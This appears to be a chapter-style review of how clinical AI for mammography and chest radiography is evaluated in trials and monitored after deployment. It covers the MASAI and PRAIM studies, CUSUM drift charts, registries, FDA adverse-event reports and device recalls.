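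When the AI was right, Bernstein's radiologists did better with it than without it. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the software is right. Take an invented reader who finds 85% of pneumothoraces alone, 97% of those that the software flags and 65% of those that it does not. If the software's sensitivity is s, the reader's sensitivity when using it is

0.97s + 0.65(1 − s)

This equals 85% when s is 62.5%. The reader finds about 96% of pneumothoraces with software that finds 96%, but only 81% with software that finds 50%, which is worse than the reader does alone. The foundation models with only a final layer trained found at most 58% of small pneumothoraces in patients without a chest tube. Software like that could improve a hospital's average while making its doctors worse at finding untreated cases.

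### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the software runs on new patients' images, but the people treating those patients don't see its output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) first tested Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 British women. The software found 54% of the cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it silently on images from 9,266 women at 12 screening sites in London.

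The AUC was 0.98, the same as on comparable stored images. But the software would have recalled (called back for more tests) 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the threshold using images from 2016, and the deployment took place in 2023. There had been a warning sign in the stored images, where the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older one. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Because the deployment was silent, the bad threshold didn't lead to any unnecessary tests.

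The deployment also revealed problems unrelated to accuracy. The screening programme's database could not automatically record the software's results, and it required a reason for every recall, which the software does not give.

The design's weakness is that nobody acts on the software's flags. When only the software suspects cancer, the woman has no further tests, and the researchers may not learn for years whether it was right. This matters less for pneumothorax, because a radiologist reports every radiograph anyway.

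### The PRAIM cohort in Germany

In a prospective cohort, doctors use the software on real patients and researchers record the results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study for mammography, PRAIM. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

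Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman. Vara's software put a "normal" tag on the 57% of mammograms that looked least suspicious. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert with the location only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. This should limit automation bias, because the radiologist has to form an opinion before seeing the alert.

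The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four views together. The control group therefore received a disproportionate number of suspicious mammograms, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis.

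They estimated the probability e that a given pair of radiologists would use the software on a mammogram with a given tag. They then weighted each mammogram read with the software by 1 − e and each one read without it by e. For example, if radiologists used the software for nine out of ten similar mammograms, those nine would each get a weight of 0.1 and the tenth would get 0.9, so both groups would have a total weight of 0.9.

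| Per 1,000 women | Software, unweighted | Control, unweighted | Software, weighted | Control, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| of which invasive | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| of which confined to the milk ducts | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, radiologists using the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled slightly fewer women, but before weighting they recalled 16% more. The recall result therefore depends on the weights, which can only balance differences the researchers knew about. The researchers did first check the method on simulated data, and a placebo comparison, in which there was no real difference to find, gave a difference of only 0.8%.

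The evidence from the alerts needs no weighting. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the software, so no weighting is necessary. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with published results when its final figures came out in January 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. After the radiographer had taken each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance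 and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

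| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

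Screening detected 29% more cancers in the software group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. The 44% refers to the number of readings, not the time they took. Transpara failed to analyse 342 mammograms, so two radiologists read each of them as usual. The researchers kept these women in the software group, so the results include the effect of software failures, which tests on stored images usually leave out.

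The radiologists knew which group each mammogram belonged to. A radiologist reading alone may be more careful than one who knows that a colleague will also read the mammogram. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the instructions and the change from two readers to one, and cannot isolate Transpara's contribution.

### Interval cancers and "cancer that matters"

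Detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit women. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, but a biopsy still confirms them as cancer. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or radiotherapy that the woman did not need. In PRAIM, the extra detections amounted to one cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 per 1,000 were confined to the milk ducts, the kind for which overdiagnosis is the greatest worry.

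An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It has usually become noticeable without screening, so few interval cancers are harmless. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, they are more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. The number of interval cancers should fall if software finds dangerous cancers earlier, but not if it finds only harmless ones. Biopsy can verify a specification written in terms of "cancer", but the clinical purpose is to find harmful cancer, and the number of interval cancers is a much closer measure of that.

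MASAI's primary outcome was the interval cancer rate, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set 20% in advance as the largest acceptable increase, and the confidence interval excludes increases above 18%. The trial therefore shows that nearly halving the readings did not make screening much worse by this measure. This is not evidence that the software prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that it "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

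The interval is wide because it depends on the number of interval cancers, not the number of women. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15

Multiplying 0.88 by e^(1.96 × 0.15) gives the published upper limit, and dividing by the same factor gives the lower one. The trial would have needed more than five times as many women, well over half a million, for the same 12% reduction to be statistically significant.

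The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it could have come from overdiagnosis alone. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the software group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%.

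Other details make it unlikely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the software group had no more of the lowest-grade duct cancers than the control group. The software group also had fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, and 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Many of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, but nobody yet knows how many. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

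### Trial results compared with stored-image results

In MASAI, interval cancers fell by 12%, and the true fall may have been zero. Results on stored images might have suggested a large fall. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer.

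The most likely explanation is that a high score does not lead to a diagnosis unless a radiologist agrees with it. About 5,300 women in the software group would have had the top score, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in total, so they must have dismissed most of the top-scoring mammograms. A cancer too faint for radiologists to notice unaided is also easy to dismiss when software flags it.

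Reader studies can also overstate AI's advantage over radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on mammograms and human readers in experiments had 0.81. In consecutive screening cohorts, AI did only about as well as the radiologists' original decisions. Radiologists in an experiment may lack a patient's earlier mammograms, and they know that no patient's care depends on their answer.

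A model can also stay accurate without helping anyone, as in the trial where prioritising chest X-rays did not shorten the wait for a CT. The largest gap Sánchez reports is in a trial of written diagnostic cases. GPT-4, now an old language model, scored 92% alone, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors who could not.

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest radiographs

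In all these studies, a person could overrule the software. Some hospitals would like software to report normal chest X-rays with no person looking at them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. One product, from the company Oxipit, already has European approval for this use, but UK law currently requires a human to sign each report.

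"Normal" is harder to specify than "pneumothorax" because it rules out every abnormality and has no standard definition. A 70-year-old's radiograph showing a healed rib fracture is abnormal if "normal" means that nothing is unusual, but normal if it means that nothing needs attention. If it means that nothing has changed, the software needs an earlier image for comparison. One study that Nash and colleagues cite used the first meaning and had a separate category, "unremarkable", for images with only minor findings. The choice of definition affects how many reports the software can take over, since many older patients have some harmless abnormality.

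Nash and colleagues report that software set up for this task has reached a sensitivity above 99% for abnormal radiographs, at a specificity of 28% to 67%. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 radiographs, 2,000 of them abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity would report 20 abnormal radiographs as normal. It would correctly report 2,240 to 5,360 of the 8,000 normal ones, so radiologists would still read about half to three-quarters of all the images.

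Whether 20 mistakes are acceptable depends on which findings the software misses. If 100 of the abnormal radiographs show a pneumothorax, all 20 mistakes could be among them. The software's overall sensitivity would still be 99%, but its sensitivity for pneumothorax would be 80%. A specification for "normal" therefore needs a list of the findings that label rules out and a minimum sensitivity for each dangerous one.

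The strongest argument for removing the reader is that patients may otherwise wait a long time for a report, and radiologists also make mistakes. Keeping a reader may also add little safety if the reader sees the word "normal" first. The radiologists in Bernstein's study missed far more cancers when the AI had labelled the case normal, and in PRAIM the median reading time for a mammogram tagged "normal" was 16 seconds, about half the time for untagged ones.

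PRAIM's results also suggest what might happen if radiologists stopped reading the mammograms that the software tags as "normal". Among the 154,891 mammograms tagged this way in the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. This calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up will reveal.

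This supports autonomous mammography more than autonomous chest radiography. Women attending screening have no symptoms, and the software has to rule out only one disease. The same is true of software for diabetic retinopathy. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, it achieved a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% without a specialist. People who have a chest radiograph are often ill, and the right response depends on the cause. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the radiograph is normal.

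In the longer term, radiologists who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees may never acquire it. Once nobody reads the normal images, the hospital needs a new way to find mistakes, such as having radiologists check a random sample. Patients are also wary. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

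### One version, one setting and one way of working

MASAI tested one version of Transpara on images from one manufacturer's machines, with 16 radiologists in one part of Sweden. In the Norwegian images, a newer version, 2.1, gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it did not give that score to more of the interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but that conclusion is based on stored images. PRAIM covered five manufacturers' machines and 119 radiologists, which makes its results easier to generalise. However, Vara updated the product ten times during the study and changed the underlying models three times, so the results are an average over several versions.

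How the software is used matters as much as which version is used. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes between software that replaces one of two readers, software that sorts mammograms by risk and software that advises a reader. Sorting gives some radiologists a list with unusually many cancers, which may unconsciously change how readily they recall a woman. Recalls rose by 8% in MASAI, a change that was not statistically significant, and fell by 2.5% in PRAIM. In Denmark's programme they fell by about 20%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. These programmes also differed in their patients and products, so the figures cannot show which way of using the software is best.

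Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, it could also distort trials. In MASAI, the same radiologists read scans from both groups. If using Transpara had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group would have done worse and the software would have looked better than it was.

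## Monitoring studies and incident records from deployed systems

A clinical trial tests software on the scanners and patients of its time. Later, hospitals replace scanners, manufacturers release new software versions and the mix of patients changes. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement representing five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) tell hospitals to expect even unchanged software to perform worse over time and ask them to re-evaluate every product at least once a year. Hospitals also need earlier signals, because faulty software could otherwise stay in use for a year.

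### Four signals and when they arrive

A hospital can monitor the images the software receives, the answers it gives, how often clinicians agree with those answers, and what later tests show about the patient.

| Signal | Example for pneumothorax triage | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner model, view, brightness | Seconds | Wrong answers on ordinary-looking images |
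| Outputs | Share of radiographs flagged | Seconds | Missed cases, which barely change the total |
| Agreement with clinicians | Flags compared with the radiologist's report | Minutes to days | Mistakes that the radiologist shares or copies |
| Confirmed outcomes | A CT scan or a later diagnosis | Hours to years | Patients who have no further test |

Confirmed outcomes are the most informative signal, because only they can show that the software and the radiologist were both wrong, but they are also the slowest to arrive. Suppose a screening service reads mammograms from 50,000 women a year and a fault affects its software for one month. At the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group, the roughly 4,200 women screened that month would normally have seven interval cancers over the next two years. If the fault doubled that number to 14, the service might need most of the two years to notice.

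Pneumothorax is easier to monitor, because the hospital can compare each flag with the radiologist's report. Brady and colleagues suggest this comparison for triage software. It works less well for kidney volume, which radiologists rarely measure by hand. It also becomes unreliable if the radiologist sees the flag before writing the report, because automation bias can lead the radiologist to repeat the software's error.

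### A running sum that signals change

Suppose triage software normally flags 5% of radiographs. On some days it will flag 8% by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the evidence for a particular change. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used these charts to test whether the odds of a positive output had doubled or halved.

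If the expected probability of a flag is p, doubling the odds raises it to 2p / (1 + p), which for 5% is 9.5%. For each radiograph, the chart adds the logarithm of the output's probability after a doubling, divided by its probability without one:

flag: ln(0.0952 / 0.05) = +0.644

no flag: ln(0.9048 / 0.95) = −0.049

If the total falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero. If it reaches a chosen threshold, the hospital investigates.

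About 13 unflagged radiographs cancel out one flag. At the normal rate there are 19 unflagged radiographs for every flag, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a doubling of the odds there are only nine or ten, and the total rises by an average of

0.0952 × 0.644 − 0.9048 × 0.049 ≈ 0.017

per radiograph. Dividing a threshold of 4 by this number gives about 230 radiographs. The real average is nearer 190, because resetting the total to zero prevents early unflagged radiographs from holding it back. The other rows of the table use the same approximation.

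| Threshold | Average radiographs until the chart signals a real doubling | Average radiographs between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 190 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 250 | 13,000 |
| 7 | 360 | 100,000 |

The hypothetical hospital group that takes 100,000 radiographs a year could choose a threshold of 7. It would then have about one false alarm a year and still detect a doubling in a day or two. A clinic that takes 20 radiographs a day would need more than two weeks to detect the same doubling at that threshold.

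The chart is risk-adjusted if p depends on the patient. For an elderly patient with an expected probability of 20%, a positive output adds only 0.511 and a negative one subtracts 0.182. A week with many elderly patients then does not set off the alarm. Luis and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex, so a week with many very sick patients could still set it off. The hospital must re-estimate p whenever the manufacturer changes the model, even if the regulator approved the update plan in advance.

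A chart of flags has a more serious limit when the finding is rare. The invented group's software flags 5,910 radiographs a year, of which only 960 show a pneumothorax. If a fault halved its sensitivity, the software would still flag 5,430. A chart that tests for halved odds would almost certainly not respond to such a small drop. The radiologists' reports would reveal the fault much sooner, because missed pneumothoraces would rise from less than one a week to ten a week.

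### Software that stops running

The simplest check is whether the software ran at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms developed in-house. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, although one, which measures body composition on CT scans, accounts for nearly 8,200 of those runs.

The weekly count fell to zero for two of the algorithms. Mayo uses a program that reads the information stored with each scan to decide which algorithm to run. One of the two algorithms traces nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans. Somebody had changed the written description of the scans it needs, so the program no longer recognised them. Staff started the algorithm by hand until the team updated the rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The right scans still existed,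 but they stopped reaching this algorithm after a change to the computer systems. The team retired it because a replacement was already in use elsewhere.

Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so a test on stored images would have found nothing wrong. Before the team stepped up its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such failures from radiologists waiting for a missing result. Nobody waits for a result in pneumothorax triage, so a failure there could go unnoticed for much longer.

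A weekly count of runs is less useful for software that seldom runs. The algorithm for nerve pathways averages 29 runs a week, so a week without any is a clear warning. Two of Mayo's other algorithms average four. If their scans arrive at random, each will have about one week a year without a run by chance.

The cause of some failures becomes clear only when they are compared. An algorithm that outlines the arteries of the head and neck began to fail more often in 2024. Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish the outline when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed. They reported many of the failures, but each one looked different, and the running average of the failure rate stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed. At the annual review, the team compared all the failures and found that most came from a new type of CT scanner. Image size was the cause, since the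 algorithm had trouble with images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The team excluded such images, in effect narrowing the algorithm's operational design domain after deployment, and developed a new model for them.

Counting how often an algorithm runs does not show whether anybody uses its results. For four algorithms, Mayo also counts how often radiologists accept a result, reject it or send it back for correction. This count misses radiologists who look at a result without clicking anything. It can also be too high. One week the count for the body composition algorithm was far too high because a new user who wanted the kidney stone results was clicking on the body composition results instead.

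Cook and colleagues give good evidence that simple counts detect real failures, but they do not report whether any algorithm's accuracy changed over time. Mayo had also built the algorithms and could inspect them when something went wrong, an advantage most hospitals lack.

### The COVID-19 drift experiments

Changes in the patients or images are usually harder to notice than a count of zero. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a statistical comparison of images could reveal them. The study used 239,235 chest radiographs that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a network that looks for 14 findings. The most sensitive method summarises each radiograph as 512 numbers, combines these with the network's 14 outputs, and tests whether recent radiographs differ from earlier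 ones by more than chance would explain. It does not require radiographs labelled with the correct findings.

COVID-19 changed the radiographs abruptly in March 2020. Pale areas in both lungs became much more common, and people with other diseases stayed away from hospital. The method detected this shift after a delay, but the network's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot rely on performance figures alone to detect drift.

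The experiment shows that the images changed but leaves open whether the network got worse. If the network was still performing well, the drift did no harm and the alarm was unnecessary. But a stable average AUC is weak evidence that a network is still safe, because it can hide an unsuitable threshold or a failure on one finding. The correct answers also came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and the wording of those reports may have changed during the pandemic too. Kore and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to test the network again.

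The method also needs many images. In further experiments, the researchers changed the mix of patients artificially, usually with 4,000 radiographs in each group. The method could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they added men, the method needed a 40% increase with 4,000 radiographs, and with 500 it did not detect even the largest increase. The COVID-19 comparison used only 500 radiographs in each group, so that change must have been very large. A clinic that takes 20 chest radiographs a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000.

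### A software update on the mammography machines

In a Scottish breast screening service, a change that did not affect the human readers tripled an AI tool's recall rate. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran the tool, Mia, on 55,916 sets of mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The mammograms came from five machines of the same make and model, on which nobody had evaluated Mia before. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

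The manufacturer, Kheiron, calculated a higher threshold from some of the service's images. When the researchers applied it, they saw the recall rate jump on individual machines at different times. The jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, and Mia had not changed.

| Monthly recall rate | Machines with version 1.7 | Machines with version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
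| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The machines received the update at different times, so a common cause such as the season or a change in the women attending is unlikely. Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each version, 0.27 and 0.43 on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. With these thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of the women in the test images and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first human reader. Mia's AUC was 0.95 even with both versions mixed, so the AUC did not reveal the problem.

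A CUSUM chart is well suited to detecting this kind of failure. If the expected recall rate is 10% and the true rate becomes 30%, the running total on a chart set to detect a doubling of the odds rises by about 0.11 per woman on average and reaches a threshold of 4 after roughly 35 women. The chart would not identify the cause, which the researchers found in the information stored with the images. A hospital that logs each machine's software version could check that log for the cause.

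The study used stored images, so the faulty thresholds caused no unnecessary tests. The same Scottish service later took part in a study of a newer version of Mia with real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers first tuned and checked the thresholds on the service's own images.

The Scottish study also shows how late confirmed outcomes arrive. The last women in it were screened in March 2019. When de Vries and colleagues wrote their paper, clinicians had still not finished reviewing the interval cancers, partly because of the pandemic.

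### Reader agreement in the FAMOS study

Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS, a system that monitors inputs, outputs and reader agreement together. It processes images inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard, where they appear after an average of 20 seconds. The researchers installed it at two NHS trusts (groups of British public hospitals) and ran 898 and 564 chest radiographs through two commercial products. The radiographs came from archives, so the study simulated deployment and affected no patients.

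At one trust, the input check marked 78 of the 898 radiographs as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other artefacts. The number means little, because the way the researchers set the limit makes slightly fewer than 10% of radiographs exceed it.

The output charts gave four signals. For example, one product reported a mass in the middle of the chest more often than expected. Every finding had two charts, one for doubled odds and one for halved odds, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 40 findings, that would produce about four false alarms, so chance could explain these signals, as Luis and colleagues acknowledge for some of them. They could not check the other trust because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they tried to extract it. A hospital that investigates harm to a patient months later would have the same problem,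 so it should decide in advance how long to keep such records.

The researchers asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the software's output for 18 radiographs in each of ten sessions over three months. Readers were supposed to accept an output only if they agreed with every finding in it. Agreement stayed level at one trust, but at the other its log-odds rose by 0.074 per session (p = 0.02), which corresponds to a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last.

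The paper's abstract says this pattern suggests "evolving automation bias", but its results section says the study design cannot distinguish automation bias from justified trust. An invented example shows why the results section is right. Suppose the software is correct on 80% of the radiographs.

| | Correct outputs that the reader accepts | Wrong outputs that the reader accepts | Overall agreement |
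|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Later, if the reader has learned when to trust the software | 96% | 30% | 83% |
| Later, if the reader has stopped checking | 80% | 95% | 83% |

A reader's agreement with the software can rise by the same amount whether the reader has become more accurate or has started accepting the software's errors. To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs some radiographs on which it knows the software is wrong.

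The rise may not be real. The researchers did not balance the sessions for difficulty, so the later radiographs may have been easier. Their regression let readers start at different levels but assumed that all four changed at the same rate. The CUSUM charts for individual readers suggest otherwise, since one reader's agreement rose over time while another's fell. The p-value is therefore probably too low. None of the four charts crossed the limits that would have signalled a change.

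The two trusts also used different kinds of reader. Experienced reporting radiographers worked in sessions set aside for the study at the trust where agreement stayed level. At the trust where it rose, the readers were doctors in the last stage of radiology training, who fitted the task around their normal work and on-call duties. Tired or hurried readers might well stop checking, and accepting an output was quicker than rejecting it because a rejection required a reason. Automation bias is therefore plausible, but the study does not demonstrate it.

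The first and last authors are affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. The company benefits if hospitals believe that their staff are becoming too trusting and that a monitoring service can detect this. The study shows that FAMOS can run inside two hospital groups and process the output of two products, but not that it can detect a real fault, because nobody introduced one and nobody knew whether the software's answers were correct.

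### Re-reading a sample of normal reports

Hospitals usually find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, in which they review cases where readers disagreed. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits are impossible when software reports normal radiographs by itself, because no radiologist has read the images. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the radiographs that the software called normal.

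The earlier hypothetical hospital had 10,000 radiographs, 2,000 of them abnormal. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, its software would report 4,020 radiographs as normal, 20 of them wrongly. If radiologists re-read 5% of these reports, they would find one error on average. If the sensitivity fell to 95%, they would find about five. The hospital could investigate whenever radiologists find at least four errors. This rule would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and detect the fall in sensitivity about 73% of the time.

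Random sampling is much worse at finding rare, dangerous errors. If the software had missed a pneumothorax in five of the radiographs it reported as normal, a 5% sample of those reports would include none of the five 77% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, radiologists would have to re-read about 45% of the reports, which would undo much of the saving. The hospital could instead re-read more of the radiographs with scores close to the threshold and check the earlier radiographs of patients who return with a pneumothorax.

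The hospital should mix the sample into the ordinary worklist, so that radiologists do not know which images the software has classified as normal. This also gives them practice in recognising normal radiographs.

Kore and colleagues point out that the sample must keep up with changes in the patients. Suppose that 8% of a product's alarms are false for men and 20% for women, and that a hospital checks 90 men and ten women each month because 90% of its patients were once men. It will find that about 9% of alarms are false. If 90% of its patients are later women, the true figure will be about 19%, but the hospital will still find about 9% until it changes the sample.

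### Registries

A single hospital often has too few cases to notice a moderate decline in a model's sensitivity. If a hospital sees 100 pneumothoraces a year, a fall in sensitivity from 96% to 90% raises the number missed from four to ten a year, and for the first few months the increase could easily be due to chance. Across 50 such hospitals, the number missed would rise from about 17 to 42 a month, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

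Brady and colleagues therefore want hospitals to send their results to shared registries. A registry records the software's output, the finding in the radiologist's report, and details of the scanner and the patient. It can also help locate a problem. If performance falls at only one hospital, the cause is probably local, and if it falls everywhere after a software update, the manufacturer should investigate. Brady and colleagues give the hypothetical example of brain-bleed detection software that performs worse on one CT scanner after the scanner is updated. They also want hospitals to record the images that the software failed to process, which would show failures like Mayo's two silent ones. The American College of Radiology, one of the five societies, has since set up a registry called Assess-AI.

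The main weakness of registries is that they use the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so even a very large registry cannot reveal mistakes that radiologists and the software share. The hospitals that join a registry are also likely to be the ones that already monitor their software well. Brady and colleagues knew of no rule in 2024 that specifically required manufacturers to monitor AI performance over time, and they expected that most hospitals could not afford to build a continuous monitoring system.

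### Adverse-event reports

US manufacturers must tell the FDA when their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device.

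Most of the reports are unrelated to imaging. A system that identifies bacteria accounts for 319 of them and a home blood glucose meter for 275. Only two fall under QAS, an FDA product code for radiology software that triages scans and notifies doctors. The four largest product codes in Babic and colleagues' table contain 776 reports, or 82% of the total, so no four devices can account for more than that. This contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports.

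The classification of the reports is also unreliable. Manufacturers classified 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death report gives a reason to blame the device. One injury report concerned a patient whose heart scan came back negative and who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst, not to the software. Many of the malfunctions reported for the glucose meter were user errors, such as using an expired test strip. The reports also often lack important details. All 943 omit where the event happened, and 73% omit whether the person reporting it was a health professional.

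Even complete reports would not give a failure rate, because the database does not record how often people use each device. Ten reports about a product that hospitals have used a million times are less worrying than five about a product used 10,000 times. A high count may also reflect a manufacturer's unusually conscientious reporting, as Babic and colleagues note about the two products with the most reports.

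Under-reporting is the greater problem. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, mentions concerns that many events remain hidden. Doctors may ignore software they find useless, and nobody has to report that. Drift and poor calibration are not reportable events either. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of disease when only 30 have it. The probabilities are clearly too high for the group, but no single patient's result proves a malfunction.

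The same applies to triage. Suppose the hypothetical software's sensitivity falls from 96% to 80%, and it misses 200 pneumothoraces a year instead of 40. Radiologists find most of the missed cases when they reach those radiographs in the queue. Each miss looks like one of the 4% that the hospital accepted when it bought the software, so nobody reports it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report to the FDA every three months on their products' performance and on significant changes in the training data or conditions of use. Such reports could reveal a fall like this one if manufacturers have access to hospitals' results.

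### Recalls of AI devices

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. By then, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), including 30 of the 692 radiology devices (4.3%). Half of the 43 were recalled within 458 days of authorisation. The eventual share recalled will be higher, since some devices had been on the market for only a few months. A recall may only require the manufacturer to correct a device, so hospitals do not always have to stop using it.

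| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

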